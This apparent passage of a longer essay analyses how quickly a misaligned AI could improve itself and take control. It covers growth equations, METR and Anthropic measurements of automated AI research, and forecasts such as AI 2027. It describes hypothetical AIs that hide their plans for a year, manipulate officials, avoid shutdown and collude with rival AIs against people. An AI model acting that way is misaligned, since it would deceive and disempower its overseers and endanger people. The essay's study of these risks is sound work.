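RAND's conclusion is good evidence against the idea that a single disaster would easily kill everyone. It is weaker evidence about AI, because RAND examined three known dangers and a much more capable AI might find others. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, makes this objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. A commenter replied that the group should give a concrete example.

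### Surviving the attack and living under AI rule

The Observatory's more important objection is that an AI doesn't have to kill everyone to take control. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which it says killed 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, about 0.01%, and led the country to surrender. But people who survive a conquest may still be killed afterward. During the occupation, the Germans murdered about 100,000 Dutch Jews, nearly 90 times as many people as had died in the bombing.

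RAND's four requirements describe an AI that has to overcome a functioning human society. Most of them become easier to meet, or disappear, once the AI is in charge:

| Requirement | Before AI has control | After AI has control |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt extinction as an objective | Necessary, according to RAND | Unnecessary if industrial expansion kills people as a by-product |
| Control the relevant physical systems | The AI has to seize them | The AI already has them |
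| Persuade people and hide its plans | Necessary until people can no longer stop it | Mostly unnecessary |
| Keep running without people | Necessary before the collapse of society | Still necessary, but the AI can order people to build what it lacks |

A commenter accused the Observatory of changing the question, since RAND had asked about extinction, not loss of control. RAND did answer its own question, but its answer can't show that people would survive a takeover, because it assumes that the disaster would end and survivors could then rebuild. Under a lasting AI regime, survivors could rebuild only as far as the AI allowed, and the AI's industry might make the planet hotter every year.

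Levin doubts that an AI would tolerate human survivors for long, because they would remain an inconvenience. Christiano argues that a strong AI could guard people using almost none of its resources, which would give it less reason to eliminate them. Survivors would therefore be in most danger from an AI that had won narrowly and still feared a revolt.

People's chance of survival also depends on how long the AI stays in power. Suppose people survive the takeover, but each year the AI has a 0.1% chance of wiping them out, through neglect, a change in its goals or a war with another AI. They would have a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of lasting 300 years, but only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000. If the yearly risk were 1%, their chance of lasting even 300 years would be 5%. An AI that permanently committed itself to protecting people could bring the yearly risk close to zero, and surviving the first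 few centuries would then be a much better sign that people would survive in the long run.

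## How fast could AI improve itself?

In most takeover scenarios, AI becomes superhuman before it gains control, so the length of a takeover depends partly on how long that first step takes. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that it could be short. In 1965, he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

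Good's reasoning leaves open how fast AI would improve itself, and the improvements could also shrink toward nothing. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, all the improvements after the first would together add no more than the first did.

### An equation for self-improvement

Researchers often model the feedback with one equation. If *A* is a measure of AI's capability, then

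speed of progress = *k* × *A*^*r*

The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* determines how much a more capable AI speeds up further progress. Each doubling of capability multiplies the speed of progress by 2^*r*. The table shows how long ten doublings, or a gain of about 1,000 times, would take if the first took six months.

| *r* | Effect of doubled capability on speed | Type of growth | Time for ten doublings |
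|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Straight line | About 510 years |
| 0.8 | 1.7 times faster | Slower than exponential | 10.1 years |
| 1 | 2 times faster | Exponential | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times faster | Faster than exponential | 2.9 years |

If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if *r* is negative, progress slows down as capability rises. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time. In the last row, capability would reach infinity after 3.9 years, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

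In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real AI to reach infinity. Some limit that the equation leaves out would stop it first. The equation could still describe the period before that, just as an exponential curve describes the growth of bacteria well until they run out of food.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

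Two things lower *r*. First, researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, so twice as many of them produce less than twice as much. Economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power, λ, which is at most 1. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 62%.

Ideas also get harder to find, because researchers use up the easy ones first. A second number, β, measures how quickly this happens. If β is 0.5, each doubling of the technology cuts its percentage growth rate by 29% unless more researchers join.

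The economist Charles Jones included both effects in a growth model in 1995. With *L* for the number of researchers and δ for their productivity, his equation is

speed of progress = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

With a fixed number of human researchers, technology in this model can't even keep growing exponentially. Jones thought a growing population had made up the difference. AI could make it up much faster, because software can be copied. If *A* is the amount of research that AI can do per unit of computing power, then doubling *A* also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Ord describes how Davidson and colleagues used this in a 2026 model. When the number of chips stays constant, the whole equation reduces to the simpler one above, with

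*r* = 1 + λ − β

Progress therefore keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β, meaning that adding researchers speeds progress up more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, *r* is 1.2. If β were 0.9 instead, *r* would be 0.8, and ten doublings would take ten years rather than three. These values are only illustrative, but they show why forecasters who agree about most things can reach very different conclusions. Ord warns that measurements of AI progress are too rough and noisy to settle whether λ is greater than β.

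This model covers only growth in the amount of research AI can do and assumes that each AI researcher stays as intelligent as before. Ord therefore calls it a model of a "labour explosion" and suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### Each round takes time

The equation assumes that AI improves continuously, with each gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, a better AI can't help until people or AIs have designed, trained and deployed it. Ord argues that the time each round of self-improvement takes, called the generation time, matters more than most modellers have recognised.

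He finds that if all rounds have the same length, capability can never reach infinity in a finite time, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If an AI's capability score were squared every three months, a score of 10 would become 100 million in nine months, but it would remain finite on every later date.

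Infinitely many rounds of self-improvement could fit into a finite time only if the rounds kept shrinking towards zero quickly enough. If they took a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time would still grow without limit. If the first took a year and each later round took half as long as the one before, they would all fit into two years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made a similar calculation in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals, and he imagined AI researchers taking over the work of improving them. Each doubling would make those researchers twice as fast and halve the wait for the next, so if the first took two years, all the doublings together would take four.

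In practice, rounds of self-improvement can't keep getting shorter forever. According to Ord, an AI might improve its scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and instructions, in seconds. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to produce results, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. The fastest rounds change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

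Suppose each round of self-improvement doubles an AI's capability and the first takes three months. The table compares rounds that stay at three months with rounds that each take 20% less time than the last. In the final column, rounds shrink only until they reach one month.

| Gain in capability | Rounds | Months if every round takes three | Months if each round is 20% shorter | Months if rounds can't fall below one month |
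|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 30 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| 1 million-fold | 20 | 60 | 14.8 | 25.1 |
| 1 billion-fold | 30 | 90 | 15.0 | 35.1 |

A thousandfold gain takes 30 months with fixed rounds and about 13 if they keep shrinking. The one-month limit on generation time adds less than two months to the 13, but it adds ten months to a millionfold gain and twenty to a billionfold one. The limit therefore determines whether growth runs away, but it has little effect on the first thousandfold gain. If that gain were enough to make AI superhuman, Ord's result would offer little comfort. Ord himself says AI progress could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the curve, since a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

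Ord thinks an intelligence explosion would plausibly have several phases. Growth would speed up as AI took over work that people had done at human speed. Once the rounds of improvement couldn't get any shorter, growth would become a fast but steady exponential, and eventually it would level off. It might level off at the best possible intelligence or much lower, for example because AI had exhausted what silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data could provide.

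### Would AI researchers run out of chips?

If each round of self-improvement must take a long time, the most likely cause is experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power as well as thought. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a future of full self-improvement in which only computing power limits the pace.

That limit is tighter when more research time goes into waiting for results. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for thinking and programming and four for running experiments. If AI did the thinking and programming 100 times faster, the project would still take just over four weeks, a speedup of about 2.5 times. Even if that work took no time at all, the speedup would not exceed 2.5.

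Adding AI researchers would run into a similar problem. If a thousand times as many of them shared the same chips, each would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. In Jones's equation, this shortage would be represented by a low λ. A thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress 126 times as fast if λ is 0.7, but only twice as fast if λ is 0.1.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes AI research in *Automating AI Research* (2026) in a way that supports this worry, although he is arguing for something else. He says the field mostly advances when people take a system that works, make part of it bigger, see what breaks and fix it. He thinks AI could do this without being especially creative, because it is closer to engineering than to genius. But if progress comes from ever larger experiments, it also requires ever more chips, which software can't manufacture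 by itself, however intelligent it is.

AI could partly overcome the shortage by choosing better experiments or by running each one with fewer resources. In the ten-week example, if AI also halved the time the experiments take, research could go almost five times faster. Clark reports results from a test that Anthropic regularly gives its models, which asks them to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the program 2.9 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

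In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explored a stronger version of this, in which each AI makes training slightly faster for the next, so generation times keep falling. They don't suggest that this could go on indefinitely, and Ord expects training times to reach a minimum.

The disagreement is over whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If they can, doubling training efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments, and the shortage eases as AI improves. If they need experiments on models about as large as the newest one, the experiments grow with the models and use up the savings. Anthropic's training test doesn't settle this, because it uses a small model on ordinary processors, far from the scale of a leading system.

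### How much AI research AI did in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Anthropic, METR had already put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what its tasks could then measure. Time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, whereas METR had earlier found that they doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At the newer rate, 16 hours would become 128 within a year, or just over three working weeks.

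But time horizons partly measure reliability. Ord points out that a model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable only at the kinds of tasks in the test. It might still be worse than people at learning on the job or having original ideas.

Models also do worse when a task calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgement matters for self-improvement because an AI that programs quickly but keeps choosing the wrong experiments wastes scarce computing power.

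Claude seems to be getting better at choosing what to do next in research. Anthropic compared its choices with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice held up against the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI is doing. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, sets out a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

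To get these figures, Anthropic listed about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, messages and documents for July 2026. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Anthropic's models were therefore judging their own contribution. If their ratings were consistently too generous, the total would be too high, but that would less easily explain the jump from 1% to 26% in six months.

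How much all this speeds up the arrival of the next model matters most for the growth equation. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying this, with access to internal data and interviews. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

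The estimate is based partly on an index that combines many tests of capability. Scores on Anthropic's version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but METR finds they have risen only 1.4 times as fast when it includes models from all developers. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

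These redactions matter for the argument about chips. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

Other evidence points to slower progress. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of capability but noted that these measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models on the results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, extrapolations from METR's work are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

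A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If time horizons on real work also doubled every four months, the gap would delay any given milestone by about 20 months. But Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the forecasts predicted, so the delay could be considerably longer.

### Has continuous self-improvement begun?

Continuous self-improvement had not begun by late 2026, because AI systems still had to wait for people. At Anthropic, people supervised even the work that Claude led. Other companies may be further along, but there is no public evidence that any of them has AI improving itself without people involved.

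Bostrom's "crossover", the point where AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, is closer. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI contributes 0.8 of every 2 units of progress, or 40%. The same calculation gives 53% at three times the old speed (1.6 out of 3) and 18% at 1.3 times. METR's range therefore spans the crossover, and its central estimate is just short of it.

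Anthropic's safety policy sets a less demanding milestone, which it calls "dramatic acceleration." This means progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI automation of the research as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this milestone. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had reached an early-warning threshold by mid-July, but METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

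AI therefore does not yet improve itself continuously, but it is already shortening the time until it does. Clark thinks there is at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. He thinks AI can already automate large parts, and perhaps all, of the engineering involved, but he is less sure about the research. He expects the first demonstration to involve a smaller model, since leading systems cost far more and take the work of many people.

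### From automated research to superhuman AI

In 2023, before anyone had such measurements, Tom Davidson wrote a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) estimating how quickly AI would go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of it. He guessed that full automation would take about 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) as the 20% level.

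In a simple calculation that assumed AI did not speed up research, effective compute grew about threefold a year, and crossing the gap took eight years. Davidson then added this speedup to a fuller model, which he ran many times with different assumptions. The median time to cross the gap fell to 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. He also thought AI would go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and human-level AI would multiply research effort more than tenfold. With λ at 0.7, ten times the effort makes progress five times as fast, so the next doubling would take about ten weeks.

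These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson's median date for human-level AI was 2043, and the model left out delays between developing an AI and putting it to use. His more recent work at Forethought focuses on the final stage. One of his simple models predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating, meaning that *r* in the growth equation stays above 1 without extra chips. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration METR measured keeps compounding, though she calls this extrapolation naive.

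The most detailed recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two milestones that roughly match the start and end of this first step. The first, a "superhuman AI researcher", arrives when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all tasks.

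They estimate from METR's figures that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. They then forecast the first milestone in several ways:

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
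| Extending recent gains in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing boost that each gain in capability gives to research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The full model gives the earliest date partly because it lets automation speed up further automation, which most of the simpler methods leave out. It gives a later date when the forecasters also require it to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because such a low figure implies that AI's contribution normally grows more slowly than the November estimate alone suggests.

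All the forecasters now expect the first milestone in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They give a 35% to 65% chance that the second milestone will arrive before 2028. If the first doesn't arrive before January 2027, this implies at least a 35% to 65% chance that AI will go from the first milestone to the second in less than a year.

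A deliberate slowdown is a real possibility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September 2026, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Companies could lengthen each round of self-improvement by checking every new model before letting it work on the next. Ord suggests making them report how long each round takes, so that outsiders can see whether the rounds are getting shorter.

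The recent forecasts are less independent than they look, because Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest reason for their revision and Cotra's extrapolation starts from the same report. If the bottom of METR's range is correct, AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by only about 1.2 times, which is the figure the forecasters use for May, and most of the apparent surge since spring disappears. Even if AI became able to continue the research alone in 2027, it could take years to become superhuman if experiments kept *r* below 1.

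## How long would a self-improving AI need to gain control?

A newly superhuman AI would still be software on a company's computers, and the company could switch it off, but by the end of a takeover nobody could. In a November 2026 lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano said that even the US president would then be as powerless to stop the AI as one citizen trying to stop the US military.

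Some writers think a self-improving AI could gain control almost at once, and others think it would need years. They start counting from different points, and they disagree about how much of a takeover an AI could carry out just by thinking.

### What an AI would have to gain

To gain control, an AI would need money, computers that people can't switch off, human helpers, influence over governments, and enough military strength to win or deter a fight. Intelligence speeds up some of this work much more than the rest:

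| What the AI needs | What intelligence speeds up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Inventing products, trading, writing software | Customers and investors have to decide to pay |
| Computers | Running more copies on the same chips | Building data centres and chip factories |
| Human helpers | Giving advice that people find useful | Trust grows with experience |
| Influence over governments | Drafting policies and arguments | Votes, laws and budgets follow a calendar |
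| Military strength | Designing weapons and plans | Making weapons and supplying them to armed forces |

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a future AI that could run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the physical world might respond too slowly for the AI to use all of that speed.

The length of a takeover depends more on how much the AI has to build than on how fast it thinks. Suppose that gaining control takes 20 years of human thinking and two years of waiting for construction, deliveries and official decisions. An AI that thought 10 times as fast as a person would need four years, and one that thought 100 times as fast would need 2.2 years. If using existing factories and weapons cut the waiting to two months, the faster AI would finish in less than five months.

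The American switch to war production in the 1940s suggests how fast a country can convert its industry. The government asked Ford for a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later the factory was producing a bomber every hour. Scott Alexander uses this example in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post about a scenario he helped write. His co-authors think a superintelligence could convert industry in one year instead of three. Alexander is sceptical of that, but he expects an AI to get the money and factories easily. In 2025, OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined.

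Governments may delay an AI longer than builders would. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) quotes Andrea Castagna, a policy researcher in Brussels, who doubts that anyone could simply drop a superintelligent computer into military and government structures that took decades to develop. But in the scenario itself, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), American officials hurry to adopt AI because they fear that China will do so first. The scenario would still work if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

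### Large numbers or a sudden strike

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that an AI with enough copies might not have to be superhuman to gain control. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for a year each. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He thinks that if the copies worked together against people and could run somewhere safe from shutdown, they could earn money, do research and become strong enough to win.

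*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* questions whether anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers who appeared within about a year, or find useful work for them outside certain industries. It still finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible, because an AI might need far fewer copies. Faster copies could also make up for smaller numbers. By Amodei's figures, a few million could do as much work as tens or hundreds of millions of people. Karnofsky's argument shows how AI could win without being cleverer than people, but it doesn't include a timetable.

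Yudkowsky's comparison from 2022, in which everyone on Earth falls dead within the same second, describes how deadly he thinks a defeat would be and leaves out the time an AI would need to prepare. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* gives one of his reasons for expecting speed, that AlphaZero became superhuman at Go in a few days. AlphaZero is good evidence that AI can learn quickly, but it is weak evidence that AI could gain power quickly, because it learned by playing against itself inside a computer and never had to wait for factories to be built or governments to act.

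An AI could spend much longer preparing to take control than carrying out the attack. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months. If the AI needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, its best plan is to do nothing suspicious for a year. If the attack then took one day, the AI would gain control a year and a day after becoming superhuman. An attack that killed everyone would take the longest to prepare, because the AI would first need machines that could keep it running without people.

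Yudkowsky and Soares tell a slower story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It begins when an invented company, Galvanic, finishes training a model called Sable, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. They explain in their online supplement, under *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among those they found plausible. Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped almost straight to superintelligence. They also say, under *Why did you pick this setup?*, that the plot follows one arbitrary route among many. So the length of the story is not their forecast of how long a takeover would take.

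### The dates in AI 2027

*AI 2027* has the most detailed timetable, with one ending in which people slow down and keep control and another in which they race ahead. AI passes human level in mid-2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the race ending, an American company starts using Agent-5 in November. Agent-5 is far better at AI research than any human and can quickly learn to beat experts in other fields. December is probably the last month in which people have any real chance of controlling their future.

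An open coup might already succeed at that point, but Agent-5 considers it too risky because people could still switch it off, so it makes itself useful to officials instead. In 2028 it manages a military build-up, and by the end of the year its factories are producing a million robots a month. By late 2029, everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity if they wanted to, and in mid-2030 most people die.

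Robot production in this timetable looks fast. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, whereas Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible by the end of 2030, two years later than in the scenario. Their estimate leaves out superintelligent management, so it doesn't rule the scenario out. If the robots arrived later, the AI would probably have to wait longer before it could fight openly, but its political influence could still grow on the original schedule.

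The timetable has also slipped once, after Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the original story, AI goes from doing all programming to superintelligence in about 12 months. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, further data had raised the estimate to 75%, which would mean 16 months.

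### A date is not a duration

In his November 2026 lecture, Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If companies kept developing AI as fast as possible, he thought the chance would be "something like a coin flip". He saw some risk even in the next six to twelve months, as *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) also reports. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking as a private citizen, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

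The table compares the accounts by what they measure:

| Account | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | The AI attacks | Everyone is dead | As little as a second, after preparation of unknown length |
| Karnofsky, in Cold Takes, 2022 | First human-level AI | AIs can overpower humanity | No figure |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Galvanic finishes training Sable | Extinction | Deliberately slow, and could be much shorter |
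| *AI 2027*, loss of control | Agent-5, November 2027 | People lose their last real chance, end of 2027 | One to two months |
| *AI 2027*, military superiority | Agent-5, November 2027 | AIs could openly overpower everyone, late 2029 | About two years |
| *AI 2027*, mass death | Agent-5, November 2027 | Most people die, mid-2030 | About two and a half years |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026 | AI does all programming | Superintelligence | About 18 months |
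| Christiano, 2026 | November 2026 | Takeover | About even odds within three years at full speed |

Christiano's three years run from the date of his lecture, so they don't measure how long a takeover would last. If AI gained control in October 2029, his warning would have come true whether the takeover had lasted a week or two years. Someone could also be confident that a takeover would last six months without knowing whether it would begin in 2027 or 2060.

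Kokotajlo and his co-authors have often changed their forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. When they published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, because it could arrive much later than 2027 but not much earlier. In January 2026, eWeek reported that they had moved their forecast for superintelligence to around 2034. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In November, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the original story. None of these changes concerned how long a superhuman AI would then need to gain control.

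In Patel's (2026) *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil agree that society needs a plan for AI surpassing every human expert, but they disagree about when that will happen. Kokotajlo puts the chance of it happening before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil puts it at around 20%.

In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano put the risk of takeover within a year at about 10%. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slowed down. Together, these figures hint at a delay of about eight months between superintelligence and takeover. This assumes that takeover never happens without superintelligence, that it always follows after the same delay, and that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time in the year. For takeover to happen within the year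 in 10% of cases, superintelligence would then have to arrive in the first 30% of the year. If only half of superintelligences ever took over, the delay would be about five months.

These assumptions are crude, and Christiano's numbers are rough. But he also said that the risk at full speed would be significantly more than 10%, which would make the delay even shorter. So his figures are consistent with a takeover that takes months and hard to reconcile with one that usually takes several years.

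### What would make it faster

A takeover would be much faster if AI already ran armies and factories. Cotra describes how governments and militaries might come to depend completely on AI systems, which would let rogue AI seize military power. Responding to Cotra in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) says he thinks such an outcome is unlikely because seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He is more worried about poorly controlled AI in today's armed forces, which could do great harm without a takeover.

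Steckler and Cotra disagree partly about what people will have handed over to AI before a takeover begins. An AI that already handled an army's planning, supplies and drones would avoid most of the delays faced by one that had to build its own army to defeat it. People might have spent ten years handing over that work, but most of those years would come before the point at which the takeover is counted as starting.

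Years of human-level AI before superhuman AI could therefore make the final step shorter, but also harder. A commenter on *The Problem* points out that superhuman AI would then arrive in a world that already contained many AIs about as capable as people. Those AIs could help monitor the superhuman AI, unless they sided with it.

An AI that hides for a year before acting takes longer to gain control than one that acts immediately, but people may see only the last day of the takeover, which leaves them less time to react. Christiano used to expect a clearer warning from the economy, predicting that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one. At today's pace, doubling takes about 25 years. A takeover by late 2029 would almost certainly come before any four-year doubling had finished, so the economy might not give that warning.

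A large lead over rivals also helps an AI, and the same lead helps more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every three months, a developer six months ahead has AI that is four times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. In *AI 2027*, the other companies start three to nine months behind the leader. Yudkowsky, quoted in a comment on *AGI Ruin*, expects that within two years of the first developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five more will have it. By that estimate, an AI that lay low for a year would use up half the time before its lead was gone.

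### What would make it slower

Competing AIs could slow a takeover by exposing each other's plans or defending people. Karnofsky doubts that this balance of power would help if all the AIs had goals different from ours and were willing to cooperate with each other. The outcome would then depend on how many AIs there were in total, and what resources they had, compared with people. In *AI 2027*, the leading Chinese AI works out what Agent-5 is doing, but makes a deal with it instead of warning anyone. Rival AIs therefore protect people only if some of them would rather help people than share the world with other AIs.

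People could stop a takeover if they detected it early enough. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares a takeover to a civil war, in which people can turn from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. Acting on the signs is also hard. In *AI 2027*, researchers find evidence that an earlier model, Agent-4, is working against them, and someone leaks the evidence to the press. The company's oversight committee still votes 6–4 to keep using the model. The decision would have been reversed if two members had changed their votes. The scenario's slowdown ending, in which people stay in control, starts from the same meeting.

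Christiano thinks weak security makes it harder for companies to slow down. If one paused because its AI looked dangerous, a rival country could steal the model or the methods and race ahead. He estimates it would take months to fix the security, possibly six to twelve, which is as long as the period in which he already sees a serious risk. Companies that waited for clear signs of danger before improving their security might be too late.

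Slow construction delays an AI only if it has to build something before it can take control. It would delay a plan based on robot armies by years, but would do little to delay one based on influencing people who already command armies. This is why *AI 2027* can put the loss of control two years before AI has clear military superiority.

### In control but still dependent

An AI that gained power through influence could control the world long before it could run the world's machines without human workers. In *AI 2027*, many displaced workers take well-paid jobs building the AI's factories in 2028. The AI directs them through phones and glasses because most of its robots haven't been built yet. People survive for two and a half years after losing control, and for much of that time the AI uses their labour to make human workers unnecessary. Alexander thinks that a misaligned superintelligence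 would want to automate the economy quickly so that it could kill everyone "without the lights going out".

The earlier an AI takes control, the longer it could still need people. Suppose it takes control at the end of 2029, when Christiano's three years are nearly over. Cotra gives better than even odds that AI will be self-sufficient within ten years, so by her median the AI would need people for at most about six more years. By Lee's median of 50 years, it would need them for about 46. An AI that took control in 2045 would not need people at all by Cotra's forecast, but would need them for about 31 years by Lee's. An AI with the whole world's resources would probably become self-sufficient sooner.

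During that time, the AI's need for workers would partly protect people. Christiano thinks many people would be reasonably likely to die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if the environment became uninhabitable.

A large enough strike could still shut the AI down, but in *AI 2027* few people want to resist. Political leaders still appear to lead, new medicines arrive every week, and governments pay generous incomes to people who lose their jobs. People trust the AI more with each week that it doesn't betray them. They would have bargaining power for a few years, but might not realize they needed it until the robots had replaced them.

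## Why do some expect decades or centuries?

Christiano's figures suggest a takeover would take months, but other careful people speak of decades, or even a thousand years. Some think AI will take a long time to become powerful, or to change the economy once it is. Others expect people to lose influence gradually, with no moment when AI seizes power. Some forecasts cover long periods only because the question did, such as estimates of the chance of a catastrophe before 2100.

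### Hanson's case against a sudden leap

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky, who thought a single project might find a few deep insights, improve itself and quickly become stronger than the rest of the world. Hanson replied that innovation rarely works like that. He argued that a capable mind needs a huge store of knowledge and many separate skills, which developers would build up piece by piece, copying and buying from one another. He expected the whole economy to speed up, without any single machine leaving everyone else behind.

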